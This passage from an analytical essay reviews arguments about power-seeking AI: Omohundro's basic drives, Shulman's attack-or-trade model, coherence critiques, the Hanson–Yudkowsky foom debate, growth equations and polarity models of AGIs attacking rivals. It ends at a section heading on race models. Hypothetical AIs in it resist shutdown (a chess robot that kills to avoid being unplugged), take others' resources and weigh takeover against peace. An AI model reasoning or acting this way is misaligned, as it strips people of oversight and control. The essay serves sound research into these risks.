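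None of this comes from the theorem, which describes preferences at one time and not how they change. Omohundro added the assumptions that the system can model itself, that it counts wasted resources as a loss, and that the repair is worth the resources it uses. He acknowledged the last condition in his *AGI-08 Talk* of March 2008, saying that the incentive holds if the repair does not use too many resources.

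Omohundro also said in Memphis that other agents push an agent towards rationality because they profit from its mistakes. The pressure to become coherent is thus greatest among competitors, but the danger he went on to describe is greatest when nobody can resist the system. Both can be true if a system becomes coherent among rivals and later overtakes them, or if its own foresight replaces the pressure from rivals, as Omohundro expected. Either explanation adds a premise about the machine and its surroundings.

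### From a utility function to a threat

Omohundro argued that a system with a utility function will protect that function from change. If a fault or a malicious agent changed a book-loving system into one that likes burning books, all its later actions would go against its present goal. He allowed three exceptions. A utility function could refer to its own stored value, or it could take up so much memory that deleting part of it is worthwhile. The third came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. An agent in a conflict might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and show this to its rival to make its threats believable. This exception applies only to a machine with rivals.

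In the 2007 paper, Omohundro derives four drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless a system's goal counteracts them: efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity in finding new ways to increase utility. He described rational systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". Suppose that the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and that it expects to win 1,000 games next year if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. If resisting has a 50% chance of success, it yields 500 expected wins, while submitting yields none. The robot therefore resists, although it values staying on only as a means to winning games.

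The arithmetic uses expected utility, but the conclusion comes from what Omohundro put into the utility function. The robot's goal concerns the future of the world, has no upper limit, and is easier to pursue with more time and resources. The function also gives no weight to anyone else. At Stanford, he pointed out that a system built only to maximise performance would ignore what economists call *externalities*, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A system's preferences can satisfy all the axioms without having any of these features. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) restated the drives without a theorem. If your goal is to play good chess, for instance, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more resources.

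Limiting the goal is harder than it looks. Omohundro considered a machine that would run on one particular computer for a year, play the world champion and then switch itself off. Shulman suggested that this design has a flaw, because the machine cannot be certain that the year is over or that its opponent was the real champion. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to having played an impostor, and counts failure as a loss of 10 million and an extra hour of checking as a loss of 1. Checking then avoids an expected loss of 10, so the machine keeps checking. Whether a real system would reason like this depends on how its designers set the penalties, but the example shows that a maximiser with a limited goal may still not limit its behaviour.

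The other major premise is that nobody can deter the machine from behaving badly. Suppose the robot could steal enough computers to raise its expected wins from 1,000 to 1,500, but would lose everything if caught. With a 20% chance of capture, theft yields 1,200 expected wins, so the robot steals. With a 50% chance, theft yields 750, so it stays honest. Its utility function is the same in both cases, but others are more likely to catch it in the second. Omohundro himself said at the Vision Weekend that even agents with no moral sense behave properly in a society that reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain.

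*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), a later attempt to make the argument rigorous, shows the two premises clearly. It models a universe made of separate regions. At each step one agent chooses an action for every region, and a region's next state depends only on its current state, the agent's action there and the resources used. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks the feasible plan with the highest total.

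Suppose the agent values the output of a workshop, while every possible state of a village is worth the same to it. Covering the village with solar panels takes 2 units of energy and eventually returns 5. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a *cheap lunch*, because it needs resources but doesn't use them up. They prove that adding a cheap lunch never lowers the agent's total if it draws only on resources that the main plan leaves idle. If the extra energy makes a better plan possible in the workshop, the agent has a reason to build the panels, even if doing so harms the villagers.

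The proof is valid and, as the paper acknowledges, mathematically easy. The model contains one chooser, and the villagers exist only as part of a region's state. If they can defend themselves, the modeller has to represent this as a region where panels yield no net gain. The model also has no chance events, so it is a Robinson Crusoe problem without uncertain weather. It shows that a single agent will take what it can use from a world that doesn't resist, but the modeller decides whether the world resists.

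### Omohundro on societies of machines

Omohundro did not conclude that one machine would control the future. At the Vision Weekend he said that ordinary humans would be too weak to control advanced AIs, so other AIs would have to do it, within a society whose constitution made obedience worthwhile for everyone. He compared the task to that of the American founders. He also proposed limiting how large any one entity could become, so that none could take over everything, and asked where the limit should be. His question suggests that he did not think expected utility theory leads to a single ruler.

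On 27 January 2009 he spoke to a Silicon Valley group called Grey Thumb on *Co-opetition in Economics, Biology, and AI* (2009). *Co-opetition* is a game theory term for relationships that mix cooperation and competition. The slides, *Co-opetition in Biology, Economics, and AI* (2009), describe cooperation as creating value and competition as dividing it. Airlines compete for customers and landing slots, but they would all benefit from sharing the cost of developing a new Boeing aircraft. A cheetah and a gazelle compete over the gazelle's meat, but both would rather avoid a chase that the cheetah will lose.

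He then asked what would happen between intelligent entities that can redesign their own bodies. Left alone, such an entity would become compact and energy-efficient, with little redundancy. Self-Aware Systems' slide deck *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation* (2010) describes this design as "very vulnerable in conflict". An entity with rivals would do better to make its structure and movements hard to observe and predict, so that an attacker needs more resources to work them out. This could help the weaker side because some problems are much easier to pose than to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, for example, but may take impractically long to recover them from the product. Omohundro relied on the general form of this claim, the unproven conjecture that P does not equal NP. If it holds, he argued, some weaker entities could coexist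 with stronger ones, and both sides would have a reason to make peace instead of wasting resources on what he called "Mutually Assured Distraction".

He had already proposed a similar defence at the 2007 Summit, under the name *energy encryption*. A weak system could scramble its stored energy so that only it knew how to recover the energy, and destroy the key if a stronger system conquered it. The stronger system would then gain more by trade than by conquest.

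These are sketches, and Omohundro does not calculate how much weaker an entity could be and still survive. Energy encryption has an obvious gap, since a conqueror might want the defender's matter or territory, or simply want the defender gone. In *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), a talk he gave four weeks after the Grey Thumb one, Omohundro listed as questions whether the side with more matter and energy wins and whether two entities of different power can coexist. Even so, the talks are direct evidence about his method. He kept the rational agent from his earlier papers, added a second one, and reached different conclusions about how such an agent would be built and behave.

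Omohundro's later papers still considered both a single machine and interactions among several. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), which draws on his paper "Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good", includes a chess robot that becomes a killer to stop a roboticist from unplugging it. It also describes how systems may obtain other agents' resources by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder, and how a defeated system may accept changes to its utility function if the alternative is destruction. Omohundro recommended building systems with cooperative goals and creating enforced laws, as human societies do for sociopaths. The full paper adds that people should first develop a sequence of provably safe systems and then apply them to all later autonomous systems.

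### When a powerful AI would trade

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that whether the drives lead to violence depends on how the utility an AI expects from cooperating compares with the utility it expects from aggression, counting both success and failure.

Suppose that taking over the world is worth 100 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and living peacefully under an agreement with humans is worth 60. Aggression with a probability *p* of success is worth 100*p*, so the AI attacks only if it puts its chances above 60%. Besides making the AI's goals safe, people could lower the risk by building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. If peace were worth 99 to such a system, it would attack only if it put its chances above 99%. People could also credibly commit to treating a cooperative AI well, which would raise the value of peace.

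Such a promise is hard to make credible, because an AI that reveals itself and relies on one has to consider what people will do once they no longer fear it. The humans in Shulman's model are therefore players whose later choices matter, which puts the model closer to game theory than to the lone chess robot. If the AI is certain to win (*p* = 1), the single-agent picture returns, and the AI attacks unless peace is worth the full 100. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the corresponding result in their model, where an agent trades only while trading brings more than taking by force.

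Both results take the balance of power as given. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses game theory and evolutionary biology to examine the outcomes, other than subjugation and eradication, that mutually powerful agents tend to settle into. The argument depends on both sides being powerful, which people who expect a takeover deny, usually because they think one system might improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up. Expected utility theory does not address whether this would happen. The economics paper *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connects expected utility maximisation with a singleton and with a "Dark Forest" universe, in which the danger comes from an extraterrestrial AI.

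### Does coherence lead to goals?

Other critics examined the first step of Omohundro's argument, from avoiding waste to having a dangerous goal. In *AI prediction case study 5*, published on LessWrong, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) thought it nearly certain that an AI of generic design *could* develop the drives, since each step makes it better at its original goal. They argued that showing it very probably *would* requires more assumptions.

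Armstrong and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that a system would turn itself into a utility maximiser. Exact maximisation takes more computation than any real system has, so the system would get only part of the benefit. A system with a jumble of values might also regard the change as risky, because a maximiser sacrifices anything left out of its utility function, and a mistake in writing the function down would be permanent. A system that could be exploited in theory may also lose little in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely keep paying for a series of trades that returns them to where they started. Armstrong and colleagues also observed that the case for becoming rational is strongest in competitive surroundings, and that groups might reach an equilibrium in which everyone gives up some rationality for cohesion.

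These points weaken the prediction more than the model. Omohundro's agent could still be read as a simplification that, like supply and demand curves in economics, can be useful even where real agents depart from it.

They also remarked that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function may be complicated enough. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed this into an objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch. A utility function can assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot always makes the movement it would in fact make, and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximises expected utility, yet it doesn't gather resources or do anything else we would call pursuing a goal. Satisfying the axioms is therefore not enough to produce the drives.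 Shah did not infer that dangerous goal-directed systems are unlikely, since people may deliberately build goal-directed systems because they are useful.

His objection is logically correct, and it identifies a premise that Omohundro left implicit, that the utility function is about fairly simple features of the world, such as games won, rather than the agent's own movements. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that finds its preferences about the world in conflict has a reason to reconcile them, and doing so will make it pursue them more effectively. This supports a weaker version of Omohundro's step. The strength of the force is an empirical question, and the argument applies only to systems that start with something like goals.

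In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the step on different grounds in *There are no coherence theorems*. People in AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley argued that none of the cited theorems has this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes completeness.

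The usual argument for completeness is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off. Suppose an agent ranks neither of two jobs, one in Paris and one in Rome, above the other, but prefers the Paris job with a bonus to the same job without it. It starts with the Paris offer that includes the bonus and swaps it for Rome, since it has no preference against doing so. It then swaps Rome for Paris without the bonus on the same grounds, and so has lost the bonus. Thornley answered that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up Paris with the bonus, it will accept Rome but refuse Paris without the bonus. To follow this policy, the agent must remember the options it has turned down, but it does not have to rank Paris against Rome.

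This reply refutes the claim that any agent that wants to avoid sure losses must have complete preferences. It also removes Omohundro's 2007 justification, because a system can choose between any two outcomes whenever it faces them and still have no complete ranking. It does not show that advanced systems will have gaps in their preferences, and designers or training methods might well fill them.

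### An agent that behaves like a committee

In *Why Subagents?*, published on LessWrong in 2019, the alignment researcher John Wentworth had already argued that an agent that leaves some options unranked can behave like a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. The table applies this to the two job offers, giving the value of each option to two members, one of whom prefers Paris and the other Rome.

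| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris with bonus | 3 | 2 |
| Paris | 2 | 1 |
| Rome | 1 | 3 |

The committee gives up what it holds only if neither member loses and at least one gains. If it holds Paris, it accepts Paris with the bonus, because both members gain. It refuses Rome, because member 1 would drop from 2 to 1. If it holds Rome, member 2 blocks a move to either version of Paris. The committee prefers Paris with the bonus to Paris, but it has no preference between Rome and either version of Paris, and it declines any trade between them.

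The committee does not find Paris and Rome equally good, because then it would leave Rome for Paris with the bonus. Nor can a single utility function reproduce its choices. Paris with the bonus must score higher than Paris alone, so Rome must score either below Paris with the bonus or above Paris alone. If it scores below Paris with the bonus, the agent would give up Rome for Paris with the bonus. If it scores above Paris alone, the agent would give up Paris for Rome. The committee refuses both trades.

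Nobody can pump money out of the committee, however, because every trade it accepts raises at least one member's score and lowers nobody's. The total can only rise, so the committee can never return to where it started. Wentworth claimed more generally that preferences without cycles, over a fixed set of options, can always be represented in this way, though some patterns need more than two members. He gave financial markets as a real example. A market may offer outsiders no sure profit and still not act like one agent with one utility function, because its prices depend on how much each trader owns.

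In a March 2008 talk on AI and human morality, Omohundro said that companies and couples often behave irrationally because their members' goals conflict, and that collective intelligences develop growing regions of rationality. But the veto committee shows that conflicting goals need not cause waste. A system can avoid every money-pump vulnerability and still contain several preference-holders, so Omohundro's opening argument does not by itself establish even the first of his two premises about number, that the machine has one set of preferences.

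Wentworth later argued that his own committees were unstable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell pointed out that members with vetoes miss bargains they would have agreed to in advance. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two trades the committee is offered. If it lands heads, member 1 would gain 5 from the trade and member 2 would lose 1. If it lands tails, the gains and losses are reversed. The member who would lose vetoes the trade either way, so each member gets 0. If they sign a contract before the toss to accept either trade, each expects 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, so both should sign. A committee that makes every bargain of this kind ends up accepting trades according to a fixed weighting of its members' interests, which means it maximises one utility function.

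The argument gives a better reason than the threat of money pumps for why a divided system might become a single agent. It depends on the members foreseeing the kinds of offer they will get, agreeing on the odds, and signing a contract that still binds the loser after the coin toss. Such a contract may be easy to enforce inside one program. Sami Petersen replied in the same year with a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences, and argued that an agent following it can avoid money pumps without in effect completing its preferences.

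## One winner or many: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and growth models since 2008

A machine with one set of preferences can override everyone else only if nobody can match it, and Omohundro's argument doesn't explain how it would get so far ahead. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They called the disputed event *foom*, where an AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind.

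*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) later collected the posts, along with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. According to Haggstrom (2013), writing when the book came out, Hanson thought an intelligence explosion quite unlikely, Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely unless civilisation collapsed first, and both allowed that they might be wrong.

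### Can one team pull ahead alone?

Hanson opened the November 2008 exchange with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can all be used to improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

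The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at improving computers. Engelbart's team went on to build the mouse, a working hypertext system and other tools decades ahead of their time. The team used its own tools but never became radically more productive, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI or a small team of AIs should escape this limit.

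Yudkowsky's answer relied on an argument he had published that June, that natural selection and human thought both search huge numbers of possible designs for the few that work well, using a search process that has barely changed. The better cats that evolution produces don't improve evolution itself, and scientists build on earlier discoveries with much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, so each improvement could speed up the search for the next. In a comment on Hanson's posts, he called this feedback a main reason why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not.

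Engelbart's case is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario, because Engelbart's tools helped human engineers without changing their brains. But it does show that, in Yudkowsky's scenario, one system or project would have to supply the thousands of small insights that normally come from a whole industry.

### How far gains leak

Hanson then listed what determines how far the best product beats the others when firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. A lead grows if past wins bring resources for the next round, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors buy parts from each other, share technical standards, or can learn enough about the leader's work to copy it. He thought our form of life eliminated every other form when it first arose, whereas farming and industry produced far less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more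 easily. If that trend continues, AI should have many winners.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added that rivals with very different designs would vary more, and that it matters how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He also noted that several people can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep others out of them.

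They therefore shared a list of causes, taken from the economics of competing firms, but differed over how much weight each deserved. Yudkowsky did object to Hanson's name for the items, "friendliness factors", because it implied that a dominant AI was unfriendly by definition. He replied that a mind more powerful than any other could still leave people alone, depending on its goals, and Hanson reworded the post.

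### What history suggests

The arrival of humans, then farming, then industry each made the economy grow much faster. Hanson extrapolated from these jumps to a new era in which the world economy would take between a month and a year to double, whatever the next innovation was. Yudkowsky found it odd that the estimate didn't depend on the innovation. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the next innovation were a series of drugs that each added five points of IQ, but he thought a self-improving AI could go much faster than one doubling a month. He thought Hanson was drawing the wrong graph, because economic output over time depends on how capable the minds producing it are.

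Hanson treated Yudkowsky's view as a testable theory. If new kinds of optimiser matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with sex, cells, writing and science. Of the five main events in one account of the fossil record, Hanson found perhaps two that belonged to the second group and none that belonged to the first. Farming and industry raised growth by about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve farming.

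This is a fair criticism of how the theory ranks past events, but it is less relevant to AI, because the brain stayed the same through farming and industry. Only one transition on Hanson's list, the arrival of humans, involved new brains, and he wrote that he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment on its causes. Three past jumps, only one of which resembles the disputed case, can't settle the matter. One comment in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again* complained that there are unlimited possible analogies and that everyone has a different favourite.

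Some economists thought both men had conceded too much. A 2013 Econlib post agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long report for MIRI in which he tried to put the dispute into terms that economists could work with. In a LessWrong post about the report, he described it as a more compact successor to the debate and hoped that economists would take up its open problems.

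The central quantity is the return on *cognitive reinvestment*, which is how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by spending its present ability on improving itself. Yudkowsky introduced it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged at once, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor to show that the size of the return and the length of the cycle both matter, not to claim that minds behave like uranium.

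He described three cases:

- **Fizzle.** Every further gain takes exponentially more effort. If 1,000 units of work yield the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.91 units of improvement, then reinvesting those units raises the yield by less than 0.01, and the process soon stalls.
- **Combustion.** Returns are just high enough to keep growth going, as in today's economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
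- **Explosion.** The first AI with high enough returns rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, and gains a large advantage before it needs to build new factories.

Yudkowsky refused to pick one historical curve as the model for AI, because different processes had behaved differently. In chess, for example, exponentially more computing power brought only steady gains in a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Better algorithms brought larger gains. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and a later program reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power.

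Yudkowsky wanted models of the causes of such curves. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months because engineers need 18 months of thinking to achieve each doubling. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the total would approach 36 months, by which time the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe the number, but he thought faster engineers should produce faster progress unless chip-making became much harder at exactly the moment AIs took over the research. Building and testing chips also takes physical time, which faster thinking does not shorten by itself, so the argument is strongest for work done entirely in software.

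### From high returns to a single winner

High returns alone don't explain why one project should win. If knowledge builds on itself, the leading country should keep pulling further ahead of the others. Yudkowsky answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could import knowledge that others had already developed. Human ancestors pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their useful genes never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. His two extreme scenarios for AI differ in whether improvements spread between projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay within one project, as genes stay within a species.

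| | One project pulls away | Many advance together |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different for AIs to share improvements | Similar enough for AIs to trade code and knowledge |
| Discoveries | Leading projects keep them secret | Selling them pays better than hoarding them |
| Source of progress | The AI's own work on itself | The whole economy of AIs |
| Effect of size | The AI stays one coordinated system | A large AI splits into parts with their own goals |
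| Followers | A final spurt turns a lead of days into a gulf | They catch up by importing cheap knowledge |

The first column ends in a singleton. Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently high returns would lead there almost regardless of the other rows. If some trick gave its discoverer superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds, no rival would be likely to find it in that time. The discoverer would also have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because keeping quiet for five seconds would secure a larger share of the universe. He allowed one exception, that very large minds might inevitably break up into quarrelling parts, though he thought people who expected this were wrongly projecting a human habit onto machines.

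This is ordinary economic reasoning about when a seller gains from trade. It implies one winner with these returns, but many if innovators earn more by selling their innovations than by keeping them, as a novelist does by selling copies of a book. Yudkowsky's winner also need not be one machine, since he wrote of *agencies* to include well-coordinated groups.

Yudkowsky expected one winner, mostly because he expected high returns. He acknowledged that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, and said this made Hanson's picture significantly more thinkable to him. He also doubted that humans would do well with many winners, because they can't install new algorithms in their brains. If the AIs traded among themselves, people might be left out, like a poor country that bars foreign investment. But if one AI in a million cared about human values, it might secure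 a millionth of the universe for them, which is still a lot of matter and energy.

### A growth equation for two projects

The dependence on returns is easiest to see in a small equation. Let *x* be a project's ability to do AI research, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = x^p.

*p* measures returns. A project twice as able as another improves about 1.4 times as fast if *p* is 0.5, twice as fast if *p* is 1, and four times as fast if *p* is 2. Two projects start with abilities of 1.1 and 1, so the leader is 10% ahead.

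| *p* | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

With *p* = 0.5 the lead almost vanishes. With *p* = 1 it stays at 10%, however fast both projects grow. With *p* = 2 the ratio rises without limit, and the leader's ability becomes infinite at about *t* = 0.91. No real project's ability can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, but the leader may already be too far ahead to catch. A project's percentage growth rate is x^(p−1), so the abler project has the higher rate only if *p* is above 1.

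Both projects could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory in all three cases. The axioms constrain how an agent chooses among its options, while *p* depends on how hard it is to find the next improvement. Someone who believes *p* is well above 1 will predict one winner, and someone who believes it is below 1 will predict many, even if they agree completely about rationality.

In all three cases the follower retraces the leader's path with a fixed lag of between 0.09 and 0.10 units of time. The cases differ in how far the leader can travel in that interval. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that fast self-improvement could be hard to detect early, because it might need few outside inputs.

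Hanson's leaks can be added to the same equation by letting the follower copy the leader, gaining an extra 2 × (leader − follower) per unit of time. With *p* = 1, the lead now shrinks towards zero. With *p* = 2, it falls from 10% to about 7.5%, but once the follower's ability passes 2, the feedback outpaces the copying and the percentage lead starts to grow. Steady copying can therefore offset constant returns completely, but rising returns eventually overwhelm it unless the rate of copying also rises.

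The equation's ratios are meaningful only if *x* is on a scale where "twice as able" makes sense, a weakness that also affects the debate. Chess ratings are not such a scale. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 18 times as much, so steady gains in rating are also exponential gains in the odds of winning against a fixed opponent. The same record of progress can look like diminishing or constant returns, depending on whether one measures ratings or odds.

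### The polarity problem

Growth is only half of the question, because a lead matters only if its holder can use it to stop the others. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein modelled that step in "The Polarity Problem", a draft they wrote in 2023 for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. They ask how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists.

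Their basic model has two AGIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. Three durations decide the result: the *lag* between the two systems, the *attack time* needed to plan and carry out an attack, and the *defence time* needed to put up a defence. An attack succeeds if the other side has not finished its defence. The first AGI therefore wins outright if

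attack time < lag + defence time.

If the lag is 10 days, the attack takes 20 and the defence takes 15, the attacker is ready five days before the defender. If the defence takes only 8 days, the defender is ready two days before the attack, and both survive. The defender has to make up for the lag, so the attacker has the advantage in the model even when attack and defence take equally long.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put probabilities on their order. Someone who expects lags of months and attacks of days might give 92% to the cases in which either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. The first AGI wins in all of those cases, so its chance of winning is at least 92%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it reasonable to expect both inequalities to hold, partly because some work on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage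 when both sides invest little. An attacker needs only one weak point that the defender has missed, so the defender must find most of them. The advantage may pass to the defender as investment grows.

In this model the length of the takeoff makes no difference, since it delays both sides equally. Bostrom had argued otherwise in *Superintelligence* (2014). In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss in a footnote to the draft of *The Polarity Problem*, one project leads by six months. Both need nine months to reach the *crossover point*, after which an AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom's reasoning depends on the projects' relative ability, whereas the basic model includes only time. Kirk-Giannini and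 Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of growth matters again if the chance of a successful attack depends on how much more capable the attacker is.

### Adding choice and more rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AGI maximise expected utility, so it weighs attack against peace much as the AI in Shulman's model did. They expect the first AGI will usually attack unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty, and the other will nearly always defend, because defending does it little harm compared with being destroyed.

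Adding rivals can make peace a better choice than attack. Assume the values from the Shulman example (100 for victory over everyone, 0 for a failed attack, 60 for peace) and a 92% chance of defeating each rival, independently of the rest. Attacking a single rival is worth 92, so the AGI attacks. Against five rivals, the chance of defeating them all is about 66%, and it still attacks. Against ten, the chance is about 43%, and it leaves them alone. The utilities are the same in each case, so the number of agents the modeller starts with determines whether one is left at the end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that AGIs unsure whether they came first will also lean towards defence, since a rival may already be preparing to strike.

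They prefer many survivors. If each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a 10% chance, while a large population gives it a faction of allies, about a tenth of all AGIs. They admit that humans could become casualties of a long war between machines. AGIs built with similar methods may also all turn out well or all turn out badly, in which case a large population is little safer than a single winner.

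Some of their practical advice also depends on details of the model. In one example the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by a day. Limiting the AGIs' resources lengthens the attack to 150 days and the defence to 75, and the defender survives because the example keeps the lag at 51. If scarce resources delayed the second AGI by the same proportion, the lag would be 76.5 days and the attacker would win again.

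The strongest assumption is that AGIs can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength, and that a leader that extracts concessions can still attack later. They accept that large gains from trade might give the leader reason to keep its word, which would make it more likely that several AGIs would survive.

### Conditions for a singleton in 2026

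The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the single-winner picture "AI monotheism" and its alternative "AI polytheism". In a January 2026 essay, he writes that to become a singleton, an AI would need a lead over its rivals, returns on self-improvement that do not fade, and an improvement cycle much shorter than that lead.

The last condition fits the equation with *p* = 1. A project with a three-month lead stays twice as able as its nearest rival if ability doubles every three months, and about 8,000 times as able if it doubles every week. Millidge thinks Yudkowsky assumed cycles of seconds to hours because he pictured an AI thinking at the speed of a processor. Current language models produce at most a few thousand words or word-fragments a second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so the leader in a close race has time for very few cycles.

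He found no direct evidence on returns when AIs improve themselves. His indirect evidence points to diminishing returns. Each further cut in a language model's prediction error requires multiplying the training resources, and algorithms seem to have improved by a steady percentage each year while the number of researchers grew quickly. These facts don't determine *p*, because a small cut in prediction error might bring a large gain in useful ability, and both trends come from research done by people rather than AIs.

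Millidge's main counterexample is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he believes did not need exponentially growing investment. Yudkowsky had written in 2013 that Intel's spending and research hours did grow exponentially, though more slowly than the power of its chips. If Yudkowsky is right about the historical record, Moore's law is weaker evidence for high returns than Millidge thinks.

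Millidge also expects shortages of chips and electricity to slow any feedback, because expanding the supply takes months or years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could sustain the feedback on a fixed amount of hardware. If it could, those shortages would do little to slow it. Millidge acknowledges that an AI might learn new methods while running, as people do, without a new training run.

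He describes many laboratories as seemingly neck and neck, but this is an impression, and he does not measure the lead in months. A public ranking of released models would only partly measure it, because a laboratory's best system may be unreleased.

A winner of this race would still have to disable the others before they caught up. Millidge considers cyberattacks the fastest way and suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at them, although he thinks cybersecurity generally favours defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it favours attackers at low levels of investment. Winning elections or buying up all the computing power would probably take too long if rivals were only months behind.

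Even without a decisive strike, a slightly larger AI might grow faster and gradually absorb the rest. Millidge answers that the others would combine against it. If abilities simply add up, any two followers together can always outmatch the leader in the growth example with *p* = 1. With *p* = 2, two followers can do so only until about *t* = 0.82, and by *t* = 0.9 the leader outmatches ten of them. A coalition therefore works if growth is moderate or the rivals act early.

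His evidence that they would act comes largely from multiplayer strategy games, where players learn to gang up on whoever is ahead. He concedes that states in the past communicated less easily than players do and wanted other things besides relative power. AIs may resemble the players more than the states, but nobody has seen them try to gang up on a leader. He also notes that security against a takeover, which stops a hostile AI from sabotaging its competitors, would equally stop a well-intentioned AI from shutting down a hostile rival.

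## Race models: many developers, one AI

The takeover contests in the polarity and singleton arguments begin after somebody has built a powerful AI. Race models cover the earlier competition to build one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) uses a game to model how much care competing teams would take if the first to finish gained a very large advantage. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom worked, issued the paper as a technical report. According to MIRI, Carl Shulman contributed to it while he was a MIRI research fellow. The game therefore came from the same circle as much of the argument about a single dangerous machine.

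In the game, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

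A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Each team maximises expected utility.

The number µ is the upper limit on a team's capability, and it depends on the technology. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which helps a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and only a little if they range from 0 to 10.

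### Two teams and five

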